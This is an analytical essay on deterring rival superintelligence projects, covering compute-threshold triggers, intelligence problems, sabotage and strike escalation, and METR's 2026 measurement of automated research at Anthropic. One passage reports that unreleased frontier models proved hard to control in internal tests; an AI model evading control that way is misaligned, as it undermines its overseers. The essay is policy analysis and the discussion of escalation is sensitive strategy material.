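A limit of 10²⁴ operations would cover much ordinary commercial AI development. Training at that scale costs about a million dollars, and developers had already released between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. If a trailing state adopted this limit as its trigger without a treaty, its rival would have crossed it long ago. The state would have to attack at once or choose a higher number, but MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous system.

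MIRI defends a low limit on the grounds that developers can estimate a model's training compute beforehand but can measure its abilities only after training, when it may be too late. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. The comparison is persuasive to anyone who already believes the danger is real, but governments that doubt it will mostly see what they would lose by stopping.

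Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under such limits the world would forgo useful AI, companies and financial markets would lose money, and the United States would give up its technological lead. People could keep using existing models, and regulators could exempt work such as medical AI and self-driving cars. One of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* warned that red lines set too early could handicap beneficial development. Another, who used to work at a frontier laboratory, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", a description that fits a cap on compute well.

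MAIM's narrower line has the advantage of leaving a threatened rival safer methods to turn to. A broad line removes that option because it requires the country to stop frontier training altogether, though under the draft treaty the country could still run older models and own supervised chips.

The limit would also have to keep falling. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability drops threefold each year, so the cap would have to fall to roughly 10²³ within about two years to catch the same systems. A December 2025 analysis by MIRI suggests that the rate might be as high as 60-fold for developers catching up with the frontier. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that large data centres will eventually be unnecessary for further progress. Developers can also improve a model's results by using more compute to run it, although *Inference Scaling and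 the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found mixed evidence that this will undermine limits on training.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better algorithms as well. They expect intelligence services to notice large illegal projects, but a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, which would make it hard to detect from outside the laboratory.

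The threat to fight over an early line is hard to believe. In November 2025, MIRI did not yet consider even frontier models, trained far above its limit, dangerous in the relevant sense. A strike on a cluster training a similar model would be a preventive attack on something harmless in itself. On Abecassis's own checklist, the early line is easier to monitor and communicate, but the threat behind it is less credible. American officials would probably doubt that Beijing would risk war over a million-dollar training run, and they would probably be right. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to accept limited strikes once they understand the danger, but this assumes that leaders will come to share MIRI's view of it.

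A threat of a milder response would be easier to believe. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities (2025)* lists kill switches in chips among the possible controls, and the commentary on the draft treaty suggests that the United States and China could each install switches in their own clusters that let the other permanently shut them down. A state could then act on an early and uncertain sign without bombing anything. But each government would have to give its main rival the power to disable its AI industry, which is one of the things a trailing state already fears from a leader.

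## The case against relying on any trigger

Abecassis and the defenders of MAIM disagree about where to draw the line, but both expect a state to know when its rival has crossed it. Other critics doubt that any available evidence would be good enough to act on. An early sign, such as a new data centre, has too many innocent explanations, and a late one may not reach the government in time. If these critics are right, a trailing state that commits to a trigger will probably either attack without good reason or miss the event it feared.

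The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made much of this case in an August 2025 essay, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold thinks MAIM is a useful start and wants to repair it with better indicators and clearer thresholds. But the four problems he describes are serious enough to make one doubt it can be repaired.

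### Four problems with watching a rival

The first problem Arnold raises is that a state can watch only rough proxies for AI progress. Hendrycks and his co-authors emphasise compute, chips and data centres, and Arnold agrees that spies should follow all of them. But better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter just as much, as American officials discovered when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised them with a cheap and capable model in January 2025. If analysts know that a rival has doubled its compute in a year, but know only that its methods are between two and six times as efficient, then its effective capacity has grown between four and twelve times. All of that uncertainty comes from the rival's methods, which satellites cannot photograph.

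Proxies can also cause false alarms. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. He proposes tracking more indicators, including talent and energy. That would give a fuller picture but also create more chances for a false alarm. If a state watched ten independent indicators, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm in any year, it would have a 65% chance of at least one false alarm that year. Waiting for several indicators to agree would make false alarms less likely, but it would leave less warning time.

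The second problem is speed. A laboratory might make a breakthrough and put it to use before foreign analysts understood what had happened. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days, which no intelligence service could follow. Most forecasts are slower, and Delaney expects fairly steady progress to give China time to notice. But he also thinks that if progress is too fast, the trailing state will learn of it too late, and if it is too slow, the leader may never gain a disabling advantage. A trigger is useful only at speeds in between, and nobody knows in advance whether progress will stay in that range.

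Fear of a breakthrough can be dangerous even if none comes. Arnold describes a spiral in which the leader expects its rival to attack once superintelligence seems near, so it considers attacking first. The rival can follow this reasoning too, which makes it more anxious about waiting. The trigger itself gives the leader a motive to attack, because it makes the leader expect an attack.

The third problem Arnold raises is that many laboratories are developing AI at once. By his count, at least a dozen American laboratories were working on frontier models in 2025, as were several more in allied European countries. Spying would also be easier for China than for the United States. American companies have poor security, while Chinese companies have close ties to a government that faces few limits on surveillance at home, which makes them much harder to infiltrate. American analysts can study openly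 released Chinese models, but a released model reveals little about who or what is designing the next one. The worse-informed government would be more likely to attack by mistake.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney add that developers might eventually spread training across distant computers or hide data centres underground. Delaney describes compute as still very centralised, so this is mostly a worry for later. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that AI-assisted inspection will help once development needs less centralisation, but Arnold points out that the tools might not exist until after a rival has passed the critical thresholds.

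The fourth problem is that spying can escalate a conflict, because spying to measure a rival's progress looks much like spying to catch up. If a Chinese agent copies an American laboratory's experiment records to check whether people still direct the research, the records will also contain the laboratory's methods. The Americans will see a theft and tighten their security, which will leave China with less information and more suspicion. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a hardened and uncooperative project as a sign of belligerence, so an attempt to check for danger could create evidence of it. Arnold also expects states to spread false information that understates their progress, which is rational when progress invites sabotage. A state that caught its rival doing this would have trouble believing even an honest reassurance.

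Governments have sometimes detected a rival's breakthrough after it happened. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how the United States learned of the Soviet Union's first nuclear test. Paper filters on British and American weather aircraft picked up radioactive particles in the days and weeks after the explosion. Even then, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe that the American nuclear monopoly was over until they saw supporting intelligence. Superintelligence would probably leave no such physical trace, and people may take time to agree that a system is superintelligent. A government could have the right evidence for months before its leaders accepted what it meant.

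### Salami slicing

Because AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch, Wildeford and Delaney expect the trailing state to face a "salami slicing problem", in which no single step towards superintelligence seems worth a war. Even the rule for countries without nuclear weapons, which draws the line at building a bomb, is easier to apply, because a bomb project is fairly visible.

Suppose researchers at an American company choose every experiment in January. By March, AI agents choose the small experiments and people approve the large ones. In June, a new data centre gives the company 20% more compute. In September, its managers start reading a weekly summary instead of individual proposals. By December, the agents are drafting the design of the next model, which three senior researchers check and sign. If the company continues this way, the changes will compound. Eight increases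 of 20% would multiply its compute by more than four. If each new round of delegation halves the share of decisions that people make, six rounds would leave them with less than 2%.

At every step, China would have to decide whether to attack. An attack would carry much the same risk of war each time but prevent only the latest small advance, so waiting would always look sensible. The steps together might still add up to exactly what China had meant to prevent. Each step it tolerated would also make its threats harder to believe, because officials who had accepted weekly summaries would struggle to explain why monthly ones justified war.

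China could judge the company's total compute rather than the latest step, but it would need a reliable measure of that total. If its estimates could be wrong by 30% in either direction, it might not detect a 20% increase. An exact limit would let the company go right up to it, as Karl Mueller also warns in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. With a vague limit, Chinese leaders would have to persuade themselves that this month's small step was intolerable when last month's was not.

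The company in this example has an ordinary reason for each step, although the term "salami slicing" suggests a cunning plan. Its researchers hand over small experiments because they find them tedious. The data centre opens when the electricity supply is ready. Managers stop reading proposals because the agents produce too many and a competitor has already stopped. Nobody at the company sees this as a bid for dominance, so nobody there would think a Chinese warning about such bids applied to them. Officials in Washington might know little about this. If Beijing asked, they could truthfully deny having a plan, and Beijing would have no good way to tell whether they were lying.

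Slow progress prolongs this uncertainty. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of each other's abilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, considers speed itself dangerous because fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. A faster race is also unlikely to be more transparent, since companies and governments have more to hide when a few months could decide the result.

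### Attacking on poor intelligence

In March 2025, the month MAIM appeared, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warned that it could lead to premature attacks based on poor intelligence. They found it hard to imagine that intelligence on a rival's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government would watch the other's laboratories with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and misperception would become very likely. Mazarr has since restated the argument.

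Mazarr believes that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the nuclear peace. During the Cold War, each superpower knew that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to devastate the attacker. At least in principle, a leader who received an ambiguous warning could wait without losing the ability to respond. Under MAIM, a trailing state that waited might lose its ability to attack, because a rival that reached superintelligence first could probably block the attack. The same ambiguous warning would therefore put the trailing state's leaders under much more pressure to act.

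RAND's Mazarr also doubts that an attack would work, arguing that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. An attacker may not need to hit them all, since a state that wanted only a few months' delay could try cyberattacks and sabotage on a handful of sites. Still, a government that isn't sure an attack would work should require stronger evidence of the threat before launching one.

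Wildeford and Delaney add that the leader may be able to deter sabotage. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a similar American threat as proof that vague lines can work. But such a threat would also protect American AI projects, and Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. They would be most likely to do so when the evidence that a trigger had been crossed was doubtful, which the critics think would nearly always be the case.

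### The reply that any race has these dangers

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that many complaints about MAIM are complaints about racing to superintelligence. They agree with Arnold and the RAND authors that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they deny that this is unique to their theory. In their view, a Chinese government that expected American domination would consider sabotage even if no one had proposed MAIM. Russia, with its weak AI industry, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They argue that MAIM adds talks, inspections, known warnings and small first steps to a contest that is already dangerous.

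In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja concede that, without cooperation, poor visibility could plausibly push states into "early or miscalculated escalation", and they do not claim that the evidence will be good. They argue that states will be tempted to act on weak evidence anyway, and that it would be better to give them an orderly way of doing so. An orderly process would depend largely on inspections and agreed lines that do not exist yet.

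It is unclear whether MAIM would reduce the number of mistaken attacks. In its favour, a mistake on the lowest rung of the escalation ladder would usually be survivable. A laboratory that suffered an unjustified cyberattack might lose a few weeks of work, and the attacker would have time to discover its error. But Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments now see training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable, and MAIM would require that norm to change. The norm restrains a leader who has only one alarming report, and weakening it would permit more attacks on bad evidence as well as on good. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that their theory did not create the danger, but this does not make it wise for a state to promise in advance to act on a signal.

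### Lowering the fear

Several critics would rather reduce the fear that leads states to look for a trigger. Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack on AI development into three strategies, and most of the critics' proposals combine them.

Under "protect and preempt", a state makes an attack unlikely to succeed by hiding, hardening, defending or duplicating its facilities. It must pay most of the cost up front, and an attacker can still target any remaining weak point. The state may also strike a would-be attacker first, which would bring back all the problems of judging a rival from outside. Under "threaten and respond", the state threatens to retaliate. The threat is less convincing against covert sabotage, and a country that is losing the race might willingly accept retaliation in kind. Mueller compares this to a chess player who gives up a rook to take a queen. Under "reassure and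 reward", the state makes peace more attractive, perhaps by sharing technology, opening its projects to scrutiny or even leaving its own AI infrastructure open to attack.

These strategies can undermine each other, since a state cannot make its data centres both as safe as possible and reassuringly vulnerable. Wildeford and Delaney, for example, describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States could harden its projects, threaten massive retaliation and deliberately make it hard for China to judge how far American AI had come. This might deter an attack, but it would also remove much of the information that could calm Chinese leaders. Mueller prefers measures that frighten nobody, such as spare capacity and a better ability to trace attacks. He also advises the leading state to stop overselling AGI's military power, though he admits that Washington has little influence on how AGI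 is portrayed compared with companies that need to excite investors.

Mazarr proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather better intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society to withstand AI-enabled attacks and accidents. He says the promise would be weak on its own because the two countries trust each other so little. He relies more on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment will offer total dominance. He cites reports that Chinese officials see the contest similarly and care as much about applying AI as about having the best model. Mazarr acknowledges that a single dramatic threshold could change their minds. There is also some tension within the plan, because better intelligence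 on Chinese laboratories would require more of the spying that Arnold considers dangerous.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, go further in separating safety from the outcome of the race. They want the United States to avoid disaster however the race turns out, without betting on winning or restricting the pace of progress. It would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. This would greatly reduce the need for a trigger, since a government that expected to survive a period of weakness would not have to act on the first bad sign. But a rideout strategy mainly calms the country that adopts it. If only the United States adopted one, China would face a leader that was harder to attack and no less frightening. China would need resilience of its own, and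 the United States might have to tolerate or even encourage it.

### Whether a promise could survive dominance

The leading country will struggle to reassure its rivals if it might later become too powerful for anyone to hold it to its word. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, examines how the United States could show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if AI made this easy. The paper describes two obstacles. A "power shift" could make today's penalties trivial, because a fine that would hurt now might mean nothing to a country that AI had made vastly richer. A "type shift" could change what the leading country wants, either because new people take office or because the same people become more ambitious once dominance is within reach.

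These obstacles defeat most of the usual ways of making a promise believable. A president could make a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break, but American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to punish one. Spending money to prove good intentions fails because an aggressive government would be willing to spend more than a peaceful one. Suppose avoiding a Chinese attack is worth 50 to any American government, and dominance is worth another 100 to an aggressive one. A peaceful government would pay up to 50 to reassure China and an aggressive one up to 150, so China would learn nothing from seeing the money spent.

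Patell and Guest see more promise in arrangements in which the United States would lose something valuable by breaking its word. It could, for example, keep many AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough to deter an attack, and a dominant United States might take them back by force. It would at least have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

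A more ambitious idea is to make the betrayal technically impossible. Delaney suggests that the United States could write into the specifications for its AI systems that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without this safeguard. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. China would also need to confirm that the known systems had the safeguard and that no secret system lacked it. That would be at least as hard as finding out whether a laboratory had automated its research, so the promise would not reassure a state that could not trust its evidence for a trigger.

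Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before gaining dominance that would bind it afterwards. He is probably right about the extreme case. But he also distinguishes an advantage that guarantees victory from one that lets a country win with little harm to itself. Even without a binding promise, a United States that was certain to win might prefer not to fight, because war would divert resources from its own rapid growth or because a few surviving Chinese warheads could destroy American cities.

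A promise could do more when the future is still uncertain, which Patell and Guest consider the more realistic case. Chinese leaders might doubt that a disabling advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy their state. If they gave each step a probability of one half, they would see a one-in-eight chance of disaster. American reassurance that halved the last probability would lower that chance to one in sixteen, which might be enough to make waiting look better than war. The promise might also need to last only until China caught up. These considerations favour making promises early, while both sides are still unsure who will lead and each has some power to punish the other for cheating.

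### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Patell and Guest call private diplomatic assurances "cheap talk" because giving them requires no sacrifice, but they still value regular contact as a way to keep assurances up to date and negotiate stronger ones. The United States and China moved toward such contact when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) describes the summit as short on breakthroughs, but the two governments made two written commitments on AI. They set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in or by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

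*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording, which matches closely except for what they call the technology. The White House says "super intelligence", because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese State Council's English text says "AI". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed on the new name. In official American usage, "super intelligence" now covers even an ordinary chatbot, so officials who received a Chinese warning about American "super intelligence" could take it to mean almost any AI system.

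Neither commitment limits what the two countries may build or includes a promise not to attack. The incident channel could still be useful. If a Chinese data centre failed mysteriously, Beijing could ask whether the United States was responsible before deciding how to react. A state that had carried out a small act of sabotage could use the channel to explain what had provoked it. But a phone call could not establish whether an American laboratory had automated its research, and Beijing would have little reason to trust a denial.

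*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control. The Modern War Institute essay notes that both governments have promised more than once to keep tight human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but those promises would not stop a laboratory from fully automating its research. Xi's remark comes closer to the activity that Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter, but each government would decide for itself what "control" required.

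## Whether an outsider could tell that AI research had been automated

The best-documented attempt to measure how much AI has sped up a laboratory's research took place at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, Anthropic opened its records to METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI. METR had data and interviews that no foreign intelligence service could count on getting, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) still gives an answer with a wide margin of error.

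### What the evaluators saw and concluded

METR's team was equal to about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

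The main measurement that METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how quickly the scores of successive models, including unreleased ones, rose before and after October 2025. Since that month they had risen about 1.9 times as fast, so Anthropic made roughly two years of progress, at its old rate, in one year.

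The statistical margin around that figure ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's choice of method affected the estimate more. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4.

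Based on all its evidence, including some it could not publish, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The low figure would give the company a little under four extra months of progress a year, which a rival might ignore, while the high figure would give it two extra years.

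The cause was even harder to establish than the speed. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

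The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a less alarming explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's models showed a similar speedup a year later. On this reading, Anthropic benefited from the same training method later, and each company sped up only once. METR may have good reasons to think that AI now causes most of the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted them, so an outsider cannot properly weigh the two explanations.

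Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a believable commercial reason, but because of the deletions, the Chinese government would have to trust an American nonprofit's judgement of an American company that controlled the evidence. METR took no payment for the work, but a suspicious analyst would still notice its disclosure that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during this period and turned it down.

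By METR's account, Anthropic had not fully automated its research. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". The company's progress had roughly doubled while people were still running the research. A trailing state that had chosen full automation as its trigger, to catch the moment when a small lead starts to grow, would have seen no reason to act. METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in May, when its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

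### One threshold with several dates

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a red line for automated research that triggers stricter safeguards when either of two conditions is met. The first is that AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate and find it plausible that automation is a substantial cause.

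In the policy's example of doubling, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. This definition is more precise than any in the debate about sabotage, and the people applying it could read the private data, but they still disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold.

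In August, Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had in mid-July. In the public version, the company said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version as more hesitant, with a central estimate just below two and an acknowledgment that the true figure could plausibly be higher. From numbers in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

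Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. In early November, it said in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had already met it. Cotra based this on METR's published findings and the wording of the policy. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

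The possible dates for crossing this line therefore range from July or earlier to sometime after November. Much of the disagreement concerns small differences and definitions, such as whether 1.97 counts as 2. The company and its evaluators could settle such points by talking, but a foreign intelligence service would have to settle them alone and with less data, and its government might then decide whether to attack.

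The words "or expect" make sense in a safety policy, because a company should prepare its safeguards before it needs them, but they would be dangerous in a trigger for an attack. Anthropic could meet its threshold by revising a forecast, without any change in its laboratories that a spy could find. A trailing state could copy the rule and make its own forecast of a rival's progress, but it would then be attacking over something it expected the rival to achieve, without having observed it.

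### How estimation error blurs the date

An example shows how much the margin of error matters. Suppose AI at first multiplies the speed of a rival's research by 1.2, and this multiple grows by 25% every quarter. It will be 1.5 after three months, 1.9 after six, 2.3 after nine and 2.9 after a year. Suppose also that the trailing state has decided to act when the multiple reaches 2, which happens after about seven months.

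The state's analysts may be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. When their estimate reads 2, the true multiple could be as low as 1.33 or as high as 3. On the assumed path, the rival passes 1.33 after about half a quarter and reaches 3 after 4.1 quarters. The interval between those dates is

ln(1.5 × 1.5) ÷ ln(1.25) = ln(2.25) ÷ ln(1.25) ≈ 3.6 quarters,

or nearly eleven months. The analysts cannot tell whether the rival crossed the line more than five months ago or will cross it more than five months from now. Neither the starting multiple nor the threshold appears in the formula, so moving the line to 3 or 5 would not make it any easier to date.

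A government that wanted to be sure the rival had passed the threshold would have to wait until the estimated multiple reached 3, when the true multiple might be 4.5. If it wanted to be sure of acting in time, it would have to attack at an estimate of 1.33, when AI might not be speeding up the rival's research at all.

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is slightly wider than the error assumed here, even though METR had the company's help. If a foreign service could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the interval would grow to 6.2 quarters, or more than a year and a half. Repeated measurements would remove some of the error. But if the service misjudged how fast the rival progressed before it used AI, every measurement would be off in the same direction, and much of METR's uncertainty came from judgments of this kind.

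Faster growth would not help much either. If the multiple doubled every quarter, the analysts could date the crossing to within 1.2 quarters, but they would have less time to use the information. If a disabling advantage arrives when the multiple reaches 10, the rival would get there from 2 in 7.2 quarters at the slower rate and 2.3 at the faster one. At either rate, the uncertainty about the date of the crossing is about half as long as the time between the crossing and the disabling advantage.

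### Models kept inside the laboratory

Some of the most important AI models are not released, so most people miss them because they judge progress by releases. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its top model at the time. Staff used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work (longer tasks that AI does by itself) and producing data, but the company had no plans to release it. An analyst who followed only product launches would not have known that this model was already helping to build its successors.

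Unreleased models change the apparent trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see steady progress with a single jump when Mythos arrived, but that the unreleased models make that account untenable. Nostalgebraist disagrees about the public models and finds the acceleration in their scores as well. Careful outside readers therefore disagree about whether much the same public data shows a lasting change of pace.

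Internal measurements can conflict too. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on AECI, or about one month of progress. But on a test of diagnosing research problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. A spy who stole only the AECI result would report that little had changed, while one who stole only the diagnosis scores might report that the company was well on its way to automating its research. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't bother to give it many general skills, which would explain the difference, but a foreign analyst might not think of that.

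The gap between public and private models may be growing. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Some employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Even if a company did this purely for safety, it would look much like concealment to a rival government. Outsiders would also lose public releases, one of the few sources of evidence they can examine without spying.

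Outsiders also learn about internal progress late. Anthropic's August report described the situation a month earlier. METR dates the acceleration to October 2025, but its assessment appeared about thirteen months later. There were earlier hints, including estimates that Anthropic published alongside new models, but even people who study the subject full time had expected little acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected much, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

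Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND warned in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) that developers themselves might recognise an important threshold only after crossing it. Anthropic came close to admitting this problem when it said of Model 2 that the company's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", which left it less confident in its assessment than before.

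Even a spy who can read everything inside a company may not learn that its research has been automated until the company itself notices. If a company starts using a new model in January and realises only in April that the model has been doing most of its research teams' work, a foreign agent who read every message would find nobody saying so before April. The agent's government could try to find out sooner by analysing the raw data itself, but it would need researchers as good as the company's and a reason to think they understood the model better.

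### How long the step to superintelligence might take

A delay of a few months matters only if the danger arrives within months. Estimates of the time from automated research to superintelligence range from days to years, mostly because people make different assumptions about what would slow the AI researchers down.

The shortest estimates are for Bostrom's fast takeoff, which would leave no useful warning time. The AI would have to improve itself using chips already in place and without waiting for long experiments. Each improvement would also have to make the next one easier to find, or at least not much harder.

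Estimates of about a year assume that progress compounds but meets some resistance. Cotra calculates that if the present acceleration keeps reinforcing itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She starts from the partly automated research of late 2026, so full automation would come less than a year before superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, also has AI go from outstanding programmer to superintelligence within a year.

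Anthropic's August report described the most acute danger as a gain of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in effective scale (compute and better algorithms combined) within a year. At the ninefold annual gain in the company's policy, that much progress would ordinarily take three to ten and a half years. The company regards even a doubling of the pace as a possible early warning of such a change.

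Forecasters with longer estimates give more weight to the wait for experiments, which many of Field and colleagues' interviewees raised, and to discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding counts somewhat against the slowest forecasts, but it covers only a year, and Anthropic redacted the details.

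The table shows the warning time in each case, again allowing three months for spies to notice automated research and for leaders to believe them.

| Time from automated research to superintelligence | What would have to be true | Warning time left |
|---|---|---|
| Days or weeks | Existing chips are enough, and the AI needs few slow experiments | None |
| Six months | Progress compounds quickly, and experiments cause only short delays | Three months |
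| One year | Progress compounds, but experiments and harder problems slow it down | Nine months |
| Three years | Computing power for experiments sets the pace | Two years and nine months |

These figures assume that the spies notice on schedule. In the earlier example, analysts could be more than five months late in dating a threshold. An error of that size would leave the state with less than four months in the one-year case and no time in the six-month case. The rival could also gain a disabling advantage before it reaches superintelligence, which would shorten every figure. Only the slowest path gives a government comfortable time to check its evidence, and on that path the government would also have more time to automate its own research and catch up.

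The trailing state would not know which row of the table applied to it. The most useful evidence would be a laboratory's forecasts for the next models and its own view of its bottlenecks, but Anthropic removed both from METR's assessment.

### What espionage could add

A spy would not have to respect Anthropic's redactions, and in some ways could learn more than METR did. A successful operation against a leading laboratory might obtain:

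- the date on which each unreleased model went into general use among staff;
- the internal forecasts, measures of algorithmic progress and analyses of bottlenecks;
- records of how the laboratory divides its computing power between customers, safety work and the development of better models, which METR planned to check at Anthropic until the company dropped that part of the study;
- logs showing who, or what, chooses the experiments and approves the training runs;
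- a copy of the model itself, which the spy's government could then test.

The logs would probably be the most valuable because they bear directly on whether people still direct the research, and a well-placed source could follow the change month by month. With the logs and the dates of internal release, a government could avoid some simple mistakes, such as judging a laboratory by products that its staff had stopped using. A long-running intelligence operation might also reveal a sudden change, such as an order to let AI systems start training runs without approval, sooner than any outside evaluator working for eleven weeks.

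Turning this material into a reliable estimate of speed would be much harder. METR saw the redacted evidence and found that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations". Researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about what it meant as a whole. A foreign intelligence service that stole every redacted page would therefore know about as much as METR did in October, when its best guess was 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3. It also could not ask the company's researchers what their figures meant.

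Some stolen evidence could be badly misleading. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A spy who passed this on without explanation might convince a government that its rival's AI was improving 12 times as fast as before, although METR's figure for that speedup was about two.

Both numbers could be right because, as Cotra explains, a large gain in researchers' speed can produce a small gain in progress. In the example from Anthropic's policy, doubling the pace of progress means turning a ninefold annual gain into an 81-fold one. If compute still grows only threefold, better algorithms must supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, and the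 computing power available for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of discovery takes about nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the likely figure nearer ten, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones are used up. These estimates depend on a simple model of research, and she stresses that the true number could be much higher or lower.

The polls are weak evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's earlier staff survey in May, it criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It also found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. People are also not very good at judging how much a tool speeds them up.

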